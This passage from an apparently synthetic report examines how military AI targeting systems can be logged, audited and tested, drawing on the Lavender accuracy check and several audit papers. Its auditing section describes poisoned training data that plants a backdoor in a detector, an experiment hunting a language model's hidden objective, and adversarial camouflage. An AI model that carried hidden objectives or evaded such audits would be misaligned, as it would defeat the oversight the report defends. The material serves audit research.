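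Once a disciplinary board can use these entries, staff may start acting to make the log look good. An analyst might leave every file open for two minutes while doing something else, or paste the same justification into every nomination, without checking any more carefully. Automatic recording helps somewhat, because staff don't write the time stamps themselves, but an analyst who fears blame may still reject sound detections.

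Stumborg and colleagues list legal accountability, operator training and better tactics among the uses of the same targeting log. Analysts who expect prosecutors to read the log will probably be less candid with trainers. A force can, however, separate learning from punishment. After aircraft accidents, the US armed forces can promise witnesses confidentiality in a safety investigation, while a separate legal investigation gathers evidence for other purposes. A similar split might work for targeting logs, although no force could properly promise to conceal evidence of a war crime.

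### The lineage of operational data

Software can record the lineage of operational data by giving every item an identifier. With each new item, it stores the identifiers of the inputs and the operation that produced it. For the timber lorry, an investigator could then trace the nomination back to the fused detection, the fused detection to the detector's box and the database entry, and the box to the tile and the original satellite pass.

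A database entry needs to record when someone last observed the site, when someone typed the entry, and when someone last checked it. These dates are easy to confuse. If a unit copies its database to a new platform in January 2026, the software may stamp every entry with that month, making an observation from 2019 look recent.

Lineage can also expose false corroboration. Suppose two databases list the haulage yard as a missile store. An analyst could reasonably treat them as separate sources, unless the lineage showed that both entries came from the same 2019 report.

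A loop between algorithms would show up the same way, for example if an earlier "launcher" label were the only reason the yard counted as a missile site. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a human operator can review the inputs that subsystems supplied to a decision.

### Reconstructing the error

Suppose an aircraft struck the vehicle at 08:40, and three weeks later a ground team finds a burnt timber lorry in the yard. The detector may have mistaken the lorry for a launcher, or a launcher may have been there at 06:10 and driven off before the strike, with the lorry later parked in the same spot.

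The investigator first gives the stored tile to two imagery specialists without telling them the outcome. Both see a timber lorry, so there was never a launcher there that could have driven away. The investigator then reruns detector 4.2 on the tile and gets 0.87 again, so the initial error was in the detector.

Next, the investigator reruns the fusion step without the 2019 database entry, and the combined score stays at 0.87. The unit's rules require a second image before nominating any vehicle that scores below 0.90, so the outdated entry removed a check that might have caught the mistake. The screen record shows that the analyst saw "known missile site" with no date beside it. The commander's file contained only the words "confirmed launcher". The investigator can now recommend retraining the detector on timber lorries, showing the age of database entries, and stopping analysts from writing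 "confirmed" when nobody has looked at a second source.

Suppose the unit kept everything except the screen content, and each analyst could switch the date column on or off. Because nobody saved the column setting, neither the remaining records nor further computation could establish whether the screen showed "2019" and the analyst ignored it, or the column was off and the analyst had no warning. The first case points to training or discipline, and the second to a redesign of the display.

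Losing the satellite tile would be worse still, because the investigator could not tell a false detection from a real launcher that had left. Losing the raw score would matter much less if the tile, the model version and the settings survived, because the detector could probably reproduce it.

### Storage and bandwidth at the front

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system has enough storage or transmission capacity to record at the required frequency for a whole mission. A decision-support system at a headquarters usually should. Even at a generous 100 megabytes per nomination, 1,000 nominations a day would take up 100 gigabytes a day, less than an ordinary laptop drive holds.

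The objection is much stronger for a small drone. Video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, and a jammed radio link may carry almost none of it. The drone can instead store the video on board and upload it after landing. If the drone doesn't return, the force loses any video not yet sent.

Selective recording reduces the amount of data stored. A sensible rule is to give priority to data that nobody can recompute, such as the input image, the screen content and the reviewer's actions, and to drop intermediate results that the archived software can regenerate. The system could keep full-quality frames from the seconds around each detection and compress the rest. But keeping only the recommendations that people accepted would omit the cases in which an analyst caught an error, making it impossible to estimate how well the review works. Keeping a random sample of rejected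 and low-scoring detections as well would preserve that information with modest extra storage.

When a decision-support system recommends a target, the recommendation, review and approval all come before anyone releases the weapon, so their records are stored elsewhere and survive even if the munition's own logs are destroyed. If a munition selects its own target after launch, the record of that selection may be destroyed with it. The munition may send a last image before impact, but effective jamming would block it, and the investigator may then know only when the link failed. A force that uses such a munition where it expects jamming accepts in advance that it may be unable to explain a mistake.

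Keeping logs longer adds to the volume of stored records. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the force keeps logs beyond the limitation period for any crime that could have occurred during the operation. Many countries set no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so the question, taken literally, would require a force to keep the log of a lethal strike indefinitely.

### Protection against alteration and capture

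People whose careers depend on a log have a motive to change it. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a file, and any change to the file, even of one character, produces a completely different fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 32 bytes whether the file is a sentence or a film. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

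*hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Suppose record 42 holds what was on the analyst's screen and record 43 holds the acceptance. If someone later inserts the missing "2019" into record 42, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute record 43's, and anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

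An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint and so hide the change. To prevent this, the system regularly deposits its latest fingerprint with a separate body, such as an inspector general's office. The administrator cannot alter the deposited copy. The inspector general, for their part, does not need to see any classified material, because nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the record. (Developers should add random data to short records, since an enemy could otherwise guess the contents and test each guess.)

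Fingerprints are also small enough to send over a poor radio link. A forward unit could send the 32-byte fingerprint immediately and upload the full record days later, and the inspector general could check that nobody had edited the record in between. If the unit lost the record, the fingerprint would prove that it had existed but could not be used to recover its contents. A hash chain also does not establish that a record was true when someone wrote it, or that anyone recorded everything that mattered.

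An enemy who captured a log could learn which sensors cover a road, what score a vehicle needs before an analyst sees it, and which disguises have worked. Encryption removes much of this risk. A forward device can encrypt each record with a public key, so that only the matching private key, kept at a rear headquarters, can decrypt it. An enemy who seizes the device can then read the current contents of its working memory but not the stored records. The device can also delete records once headquarters confirms receipt.

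This moves the risk to the central archive, which becomes a valuable target for spies and can be exposed by careless insiders. Stumborg and colleagues recommend limiting access and recording every request to see the logs, including refused ones. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a force may reasonably store the names of human informants separately.

### Why replay can fail

The simplest reason an investigator may be unable to reconstruct a recommendation is that the model has changed. If developers replaced version 4.2 of a detector and deleted its weights, the investigator can test only its successor, which may correctly classify a timber lorry that version 4.2 misidentified. Stumborg and colleagues therefore ask whether developers retain all previous versions of the algorithms and training data. Archiving a detector is cheap, but the investigator also needs the software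 libraries it ran on, and sometimes the same type of processor.

Commercial models are harder to archive because the vendor may hold the weights and retire old versions on its own schedule. Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models would make version changes more frequent. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a secondary account of GAO's October 2026 review, reports that the Air Force said contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. A contract guaranteeing access to old versions would solve part of this problem if the force negotiates it before buying.

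The log must also contain a copy of the database entries as they stood when the system made the recommendation, because a later replay that queries the live database will retrieve its current entries, which may have changed.

Some software also returns different outputs for identical inputs. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. A detector might return 0.8700 on one run and 0.8699 on the next, which matters only if the threshold lies between them. A failed replay therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the log.

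Language models magnify such differences because each word they generate influences those that follow. They usually draw each word at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can switch off the random draw or fix its starting value, but small rounding differences can still change one word and, through it, the rest of the text. The output also depends on hidden instructions, earlier messages and any documents the system retrieved.

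Suppose a language model summarised twelve reports on the haulage yard for the analyst and omitted that the missile sighting dated from 2019. An investigator might run the same request 100 times and find the date missing from 30 summaries. That would give a useful estimate of how often the model makes the mistake, but the investigator would still need the stored text to know what the analyst read that morning. For language models, the log therefore has to contain the full request, the retrieved documents and the exact answer.

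### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a guide to the documentation an AI project should keep. It contains assessment questions for project teams, from planning to use, and marks some as "gates" to clear before the next stage. In "Log for Traceability", one of its six groups of activities, the team verifies its documentation and passes on lessons learned.

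The questions for the development stage, in the Department of Defense's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, cover several kinds of document:

- data, model and system cards, which are short standard descriptions that the team updates and that people with different levels of expertise can understand
- a traceability matrix, which links each model version to its test results
- data provenance, including where the data came from, why and by whom it was collected, who labelled it and how anyone changed it
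- an explanation of the system's decision, included automatically in its output

Other questions concern contracts and prompt the team to secure access for model auditing, avoid proprietary data formats and agree with suppliers on who is accountable if something goes wrong. For the launcher detector, an investigator could see from the matrix which tests version 4.2 had passed, and the contract would determine whether the investigator could run that version. But these questions are mostly about the project, so a team could answer all of them and still keep no record of what an analyst saw at 07:42.

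More documents do not always help the reader. The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of training slides on the traceability principle, recommends model cards and standard datasheets but warns that extra transparency can add complexity.

The toolkit does not make any of this documentation compulsory either. Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) reported that the Pentagon described the process as voluntary when it released the toolkit in November 2023, and the toolkit itself disclaims any legal or policy authority. It gave weapons projects the option of using its documents to show that they met the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. A version for generative AI followed in December 2024, according to *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office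 (CDAO).

The toolkit was still official guidance in July 2026, when CDAO's online self-assessment guide, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, included a question on whether organisations were using the toolkit effectively. How many projects do so is unknown, and there are signs of weak support. According to HigherGov, which republishes government budget documents, developing and validating the toolkit is a key focus of CDAO's Responsible AI Division. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports from GAO's findings that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

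According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps response in the same review was that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If those tools include the toolkit, it is missing from the networks where much of the targeting work takes place.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 review, records that the Pentagon placed CDAO, the office behind the toolkit, under its research and engineering chief in August 2025. A later announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes a Department of War Super Intelligence Office that supports the Maven Smart System and has a new website. It says existing operational programmes will continue, but it is unclear whether they include the toolkit.

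## Testing and inspecting the model

Good records can explain a single mistake after it happens, but an auditor has to test the model to learn how often it makes mistakes, preferably before anyone acts on its output. How much the tests can establish depends on how much of the system the auditor can see and whether there are enough suitable test cases.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with black-box access submits images to the launcher detector and sees only the labels and scores it returns. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car and argue that it is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Developers' documents cannot replace it, because the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, for example if training starts from different random weights. The auditor therefore has to test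 the actual model the unit uses. The contractor does not have to reveal its code, and the auditor can run the same test on another contractor's detector or on a later version.

If the developers also hand over their test data, the auditor can recompute the accuracy they reported, check the labels by eye and break the results down by terrain or season. Suppose the developers reported 97% accuracy, but many test images show the same twenty lorries as the training images, photographed seconds apart. The 97% then mostly measures how well the detector recognises vehicles it was trained on. To notice this, the auditor also needs the training images, or at least a list of when and where they were taken.

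*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for much deeper access. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, and use this to design, say, a tarpaulin pattern that makes the detector label a launcher as a lorry. An auditor who sees only outputs can also search for such patterns, but has to estimate the effects of pixel changes from a very large number of queries. Development records are more useful for tracing a fault to its source. If the detector misses launchers under camouflage netting, the records might show that the training set contained no examples of them.

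| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Error rates on the auditor's own images | Whether the developers' own figures are sound, and why errors occur |
| Outputs and the developers' test data | Whether the reported accuracy is reproducible, whether the labels are right, and which subgroups have the most errors | Whether training and test images overlap, and most hidden faults |
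| Weights and development records | Specially constructed failures, overlap between datasets, and the source of many faults | Behaviour in conditions that nobody thought to test |

The two papers are closer in position than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show whether developers followed good practice, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors who have to check many systems cannot tailor their procedure to each one. This argument is reasonable for hiring software, their main example, but weaker for targeting, where a force uses relatively few models and an error can kill someone.

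Deeper access is most valuable if someone may have tampered with the model. An enemy who slipped altered images into the training data could cause the detector to ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. Ordinary test images would not include the mark, so the detector would pass. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding such backdoors. A small 2025 experiment is consistent with this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams all had both, so the experiment can't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

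The usual objection to deep access is that auditors might leak what they see. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in a secure room at the developer's site, or write their tests using a mock version of the model and receive only the results of running them on the real one. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. Armed forces already have secure rooms and security clearances, so they can let auditors in more easily than most companies can.

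An auditor should also state what access the audit had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "assurance levels" for companies that build the most advanced AI. At the moderate level, auditors work for at least several months, with partial access to key systems, subsets of the training data and interviews with staff. At the high level, they have white-box access and work for several years. Military auditors could attach a level to each verdict in the same way, so that readers can distinguish a thorough audit from a brief one based only on the contractor's demonstration.

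### How many tests a rare error needs

Suppose an auditor shows the detector 300 lorries and it labels none of them as a launcher. The detector's true error rate might be zero, or it might be one in 500 and the auditor happened not to meet an error. If the detector errs with probability *p* on each lorry, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

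*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 trials without an error, the auditor can claim that the error rate is below 1%, but nothing stronger. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% claim from about 300 to about 475.

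The hypothetical province has 990 lorries and ten launchers. A detector that mislabelled 1% of the lorries would label about ten of them as launchers, matching the number of real ones. A detector could therefore score perfectly on a test of 300 lorries and still be wrong in half of the cases it labels "launcher" in the province.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Three hundred frames from a ten-second video of one lorry amount to little more than one trial. The test lorries must also resemble those the detector will be used on, and an enemy will try to make its lorries look different. If it learns that a certain kind of netting defeats the detector, it will use that netting widely. The 3/*n* bound is a guide to errors in ordinary conditions. To estimate how the detector performs against deliberate deception, an auditor has to try to deceive it.

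### Failures hidden by an average

Suppose the developers test the detector on 1,000 vehicles. It makes 18 errors on the 900 that stand on sand and 30 errors on the 100 that stand in snow. The overall error rate is 4.8%, so the developers can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although the detector makes errors on 30% of the vehicles in snow. If the force then sends the same detector to a northern theatre where 90% of vehicles stand in snow, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 27%. The rate rises because the developers chose a test set with a much smaller share of vehicles in snow than the theatre has.

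*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) makes a related criticism of Technology Readiness Levels, the Pentagon's nine-step scale for judging how mature a technology is. A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A tank that completes a demonstration will probably perform much the same the next day, but a detector that works in clear weather may fail in fog. Browne and Bailey want evidence of error rates across many scenarios, perhaps from thousands of simulated cases, and a separate check that the data suit the mission. Their desert, jungle and fog examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but Maven's early difficulties in Ukraine were a real case of this problem.

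Testing every subgroup can require thousands of images. Three terrains, two seasons and two types of sensor make twelve combinations, and 300 clean trials in each would take 3,600 images. Each of the twelve bounds also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46%. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor would need about 550 clean trials per combination, or 6,600 in all. A force may not have 550 different images for some combinations, such as launchers in deep snow. Computer-generated images can help, but someone still has to check with real images that the detector responds to both kinds in the same way. If that is impossible, the auditor should report the combination as untested.

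### The reported check of Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure from a recent war is for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly nominated people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose joint investigation is available as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of its results. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

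A random sample was the right method, and several hundred is a respectable size. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% interval is:

*0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.9 ± 0.034*

The true figure would then probably be between 86.6% and 93.4%. A sample of 500 would narrow the range only slightly, to between 87.4% and 92.6%.

An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas. With a sample of 300, the interval around that estimate runs from about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

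These numbers are reliable only if the people in the sample resembled those on the full list. The officers gave a reason to doubt this when they said that the threshold for marking someone moved, and that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. A lower threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, which would normally raise the share of errors, so an accuracy figure measured at one threshold does not carry over to another.

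Pre-war estimates of Hamas's size also make it less likely that 90% of the people on Lavender's longest list were fighters. The AI Incident Database's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), a copy of the Guardian's report, gives US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 people listed were correctly identified, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, more than the estimated membership of the whole wing. The figures do not strictly conflict, because the list also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the estimates were loose.

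The accuracy figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Neither report gives the definition used in the accuracy check. Suppose the checkers used the same loose definition, and 30 of the 270 "correct" people in a sample of 300 were police officers or civil defence workers. Only 80% of the sample would then be fighters, and the number of people wrongly on the list would be 7,400 instead of 3,700. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because the checkers would still count such people as correct.

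An auditor would therefore want a written definition of a correct answer, and checkers who use evidence the model did not use. The officers said that Palestinians often changed phones or gave them to relatives. A checker who confirmed a person's identity from the same phone records would repeat the model's mistake. Even a sound figure of 90% would leave out how many militants Lavender missed and whether the person marked was in the building when the bomb fell.

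The Israeli military rejects the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

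The denial seems to conflict with a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained. In it, the commander of a military data-science centre described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold that staff set. However, he may have been describing a different tool, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

The Guardian's report does not independently confirm +972's, because both rely on testimony that the same six officers gave to one journalist. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. An auditor with access to the software and its logs could find out fairly quickly whether the software produces a rating for each person.

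### Registering tests in advance

Even a test with clear definitions can mislead if the developers choose which results to report. Suppose a contract requires 85% accuracy and the detector's true accuracy is 80%. The detector has about a 13% chance of scoring 85 or more by luck on a random test of 100 images. A contractor that runs twenty such tests, each with new images, has about a 94% chance of passing at least once. It could then accurately report a passing test and leave out the rest.

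*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) defines probability hacking as adjusting performance metrics in ways that make the accuracy rate untrustworthy, and illustrates it with two invented scenarios about systems that detect hostile drones. In one, a start-up wins a tender with software trained and validated only on fixed-wing drones. Attackers then send a drone with rotors to a public event, and the radar misses it. In the other, a military buyer demands at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model on data from clear, dry weather, an employee manipulates the accuracy figure, and the company cites trade secrets when the buyer later asks about the research design. During a hailstorm, the system triggers too early and the base has no time to reload.

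They propose preregistration, in which the supplier would record its research design, including later updates, before anyone knows the results. Buyers would make this a condition of procurement. For the launcher detector, the record might contain the source and number of test images, the subgroups, the definition of an error, the score threshold, the pass mark and the number of attempts. The contractor that ran twenty tests would have to report all twenty, with an average score of about 80%.

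Registration would not reliably have prevented either disaster. The start-up's record would have exposed the gap only if the form had a field for the types of drone the data covered, or if a reader had thought to ask. A dishonest employee can register a proper design and then falsify the result. The buyer can guard against falsification better by keeping a set of images that the supplier has never seen and running the final test on them itself. This test would expose an inflated figure even if, as Janssens and Middeldorp say, probability hacking itself is very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards.

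Registration need not reveal anything to an enemy. The supplier could file the design in a classified registry or deposit only a cryptographic hash of it with an inspector general. A team that retrains its model every week could register one standing plan and apply it to each version.

Janssens and Middeldorp also warn that demanding high accuracy tempts suppliers to adjust the metrics, and argue that a trustworthy figure matters more than a high one. A buyer needs both, because an accuracy of 55%, even if honestly measured, would rule out most uses of the launcher detector.

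### What explanation methods add

When an auditor finds errors, a coloured overlay of the pixels that raised the detector's score can suggest a cause. If the detector labels a lorry as a launcher, for example, the overlay might highlight a garrison fence behind it. An auditor who then suspects that the detector relies on fences to identify launchers can check by editing the fence out of 50 images and measuring whether the scores fall.

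The check is necessary because the overlay may be wrong. Casper and colleagues report that explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs often fail to identify which features caused a result, and that a developer can exploit them to produce innocent explanations for harmful decisions. Some overlay methods give nearly the same picture after someone scrambles the model's weights. These overlays mostly trace the edges of objects in the image and reveal little about the detector.

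An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can also use a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from them. Suppose the auditor worries that the detector relies on sand in the background. If a well-designed probe cannot predict from the internal values whether the image contained sand, the detector is unlikely to be using it. If the probe can, the auditor has learned less, because the internal values may encode the sand without it affecting the score. To find out whether it does, the auditor would have to paste the same vehicle onto different backgrounds and compare the scores.

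Language models can explain their own outputs, which makes them easy to over-trust. Casper and colleagues find that these explanations tend not to reflect how the model reached its output. If a model leaves the date of a sighting out of its summary and later explains that the date seemed irrelevant, that explanation is weak evidence of why the date was omitted. A better method is to change one feature of the source reports at a time and count how often the model omits the date.

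More ambitious methods try to describe a model's inner workings in general. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. Casper and colleagues described them in 2024 as a possible way to scale up such analysis. In 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. These methods are good at suggesting what to test next, but none is yet good enough for an auditor to certify a targeting model without testing it.

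### Who should do the auditing

Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI worsens the old problem of government secrecy. Security agencies already work behind classification, and they are now adopting models whose reasoning is hard to understand. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) summarises Deeks's argument that each of the bodies that normally check the executive becomes less able to do so. Government lawyers struggle to trace the training data, especially if a contractor trained the model. Legislators may not learn what made a weapon fail or whether AI contributed to civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

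Researchers outside government face the same difficulty. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that without privileged access it is hard to tell what part a decision-support system played in a particular use of force.

Internal testers have the best access of any auditors and usually the most technical skill. They can find that a detector fails in snow and have it retrained before anyone uses it. Verma and colleagues note that an external audit that begins after deployment may come too late to prevent some of the harm. But internal testers work for an organisation that wants the system in service, and their superiors can leave their findings out of the briefing.

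Inspectors general work inside a department but have legal protections and report to both the legislature and the head of the department. They can see classified material and demand documents. Their independence has limits, at least in the United States. The defence secretary can legally stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed that inspector general along with more than a dozen others. Inspectors general also tend to employ accountants and investigators, and would have to recruit or borrow people who can test a neural network.

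Deeks proposes an expert board of cleared outsiders, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes. Such a board could combine technical skill with distance from the programme office, depending on who appoints and pays its members. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. A cleared expert paid by the contractor would be an external auditor. The board could also be vulnerable to dismissals. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed three of its members.

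Legislators have the most power because they can refuse funding and summon officials. Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk uses of AI, similar to those it receives on covert action. Patel supports this but doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports. She also points out that covert-action reports concern separate, identifiable decisions, whereas a targeting system may run all day, so Congress would have to define which events trigger a report. Deeks suspects that Congress may have little interest in oversight while both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

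These weaknesses differ enough that the auditors could compensate for one another's. Internal testers could run most of the tests, and cleared outsiders could repeat a random selection of them on sealed images. If the outsiders reported to an inspector general and a congressional committee at the same time, no single official could suppress the result. Committee members would not need to understand neural networks to ask why a detector that failed in snow was being used in winter.

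### Audits that approve without detecting faults

Critics of auditing argue that it can make a bad system look respectable. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation may learn to produce the documents auditors like, and the certificate then reassures people about a system that nobody has properly examined.

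The Lavender account, if accurate, is a serious example of staff treating a test result as a reason to stop looking for errors. A check had found an error rate of 10%. One officer said that staff at first looked for mistakes in the system's output, then moved to the 20-second reviews once it seemed to be right most of the time.

Cen and Alur's work suggests a partial reply, which is to shift the burden of proof. They treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. Suppose the rule allows the detector to mislabel at most 1% of lorries, and the auditor can obtain only 30 test images. If the auditor presumes that the detector complies and tests at the usual 5% significance level, it takes at least two errors to reject it. A detector that mislabels 5% of lorries would pass 55% of such audits. The contractor also has no reason to supply more images.

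If the auditor presumes that the detector does not comply, even 30 clean results are not enough, because they support only the conclusion that its error rate is below 9.5%. The contractor has to supply about 300 images, and the detector has to get all of them right. A detector with a 5% error rate has practically no chance of doing so. But a detector with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would also fail 78% of the time, because it would make at least one error in 300 trials. A larger test that allows a few errors would be fairer to such a detector but would take longer.

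An inspector general can also test the auditors by giving them a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic's researchers did, and seeing whether they find it. Approval should specify the model version and the conditions it covers, so that a detector approved for use in sand is not treated as approved for snow.

In wartime, a commander may reasonably want to use a detector that has not yet met the standard, because waiting could also lead to deaths. The auditor can then approve a narrower use, such as choosing which vehicles a drone should look at more closely, but not allow the detector's labels to be used in target nominations until the tests are complete.

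## Disclosing training data and what it costs in security

An auditor can only test a detector in conditions that someone has thought to try, and the detector's training data is a good guide to choosing them. If the launcher detector learned from 40,000 images of vehicles on sand and 200 of vehicles in snow, the auditor should start by testing it in snow. An enemy with the same information might wait for snow before moving a launcher.

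Outsiders seldom see military training data. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, write that there is no transparency about military datasets or the assumptions they contain. That is slightly too strong, because defence bodies have published a few datasets. Outside researchers' work on these datasets is the best evidence of what disclosure achieves.

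### What an inspector can find

The number of examples of each kind of object is the easiest thing to check in a training set. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in xView, a public set of satellite images, the most common classes have hundreds of thousands of examples and the rarest has fewer than 1,000. Networks tend to recognise rare classes less well, but counts are only a rough guide. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, report that their detectors scored below 1% for average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, on two classes that each had more than 1,000 examples: pickup trucks, and huts or tents. The detectors did best on large objects against plain backgrounds, such as aircraft on runways.

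An inspector who can see the images can also check the labels. For xView, experts labelled a sample of each batch and compared their labels with the annotators'. A batch passed if the annotators had found at least 95% of the experts' objects and at least 75% of the annotators' boxes matched one of the experts', so up to a quarter of the boxes in an accepted sample could be wrong. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators sometimes labelled a group of objects as one. In a training set for targeting, the definition of a label can matter more than these errors. Lavender's training data reportedly used "Hamas operative" for civil defence workers, and an inspector who did not ask what the term covered would have found the labels consistent.

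Training data can also contain proxies, which are features that often accompany what a model is meant to detect and that it may learn to rely on instead. *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them too. Another system might learn to classify any group of armed men as a target, including hunters or guests at a celebration where people customarily carry rifles. An inspector who found that nearly everyone labelled "threat" in the training data had a prepaid card, and that the data included hardly any migrant workers, could predict that the system would wrongly mark migrant workers with prepaid cards as threats.

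Some people may be missing from the training data altogether. Bruun and Bo point out that a system for detecting civilians near a target may overlook people in wheelchairs if few appear in its data. The drawback of fixing this is that a force has to collect more information about the local population to represent it in the data.

An inspector can seldom tell from the images alone whether they were collected lawfully. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, cites reports that Clearview AI supplied Ukraine with facial recognition software trained on more than two billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte. To judge such a collection, an inspector needs to know who gathered it, why, how and under which country's law. CIGI lists these questions along with others about storage, processing, ownership and resale. They resemble the questions in the "datasheets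 for datasets" that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, which are standard documents that record how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for.

### From a gap in the data to a failure

Some gaps in training data allow fairly exact predictions of how a model will perform. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. A vehicle's radar image changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the sensor looks down. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. At angles missing from the training data, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

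The network made more errors when only some vehicle types lacked training images at an angle than when all of them did. In one experiment, the training data included all 40 types at 15° but only 30 types at 60°. When tested on the other ten types at 60°, the network was right 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of these test images as one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30.

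Suppose the launcher detector's training data contains launchers at both 15° and 60°, but timber lorries only at 15°. An inspector can predict that the detector will often mislabel timber lorries seen from steeply above, quite possibly as launchers. To predict this, the inspector needs only a table showing the number of images of each vehicle type at each angle. Shaya proposes using the same information during operations, so that software passes an image to an analyst if its angle is far from the nearest training angle for any candidate vehicle.

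Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. The networks also could not output "unknown", and they learned from only 230 images per vehicle type, so the losses might be smaller with more data.

### A failure the data does not reveal

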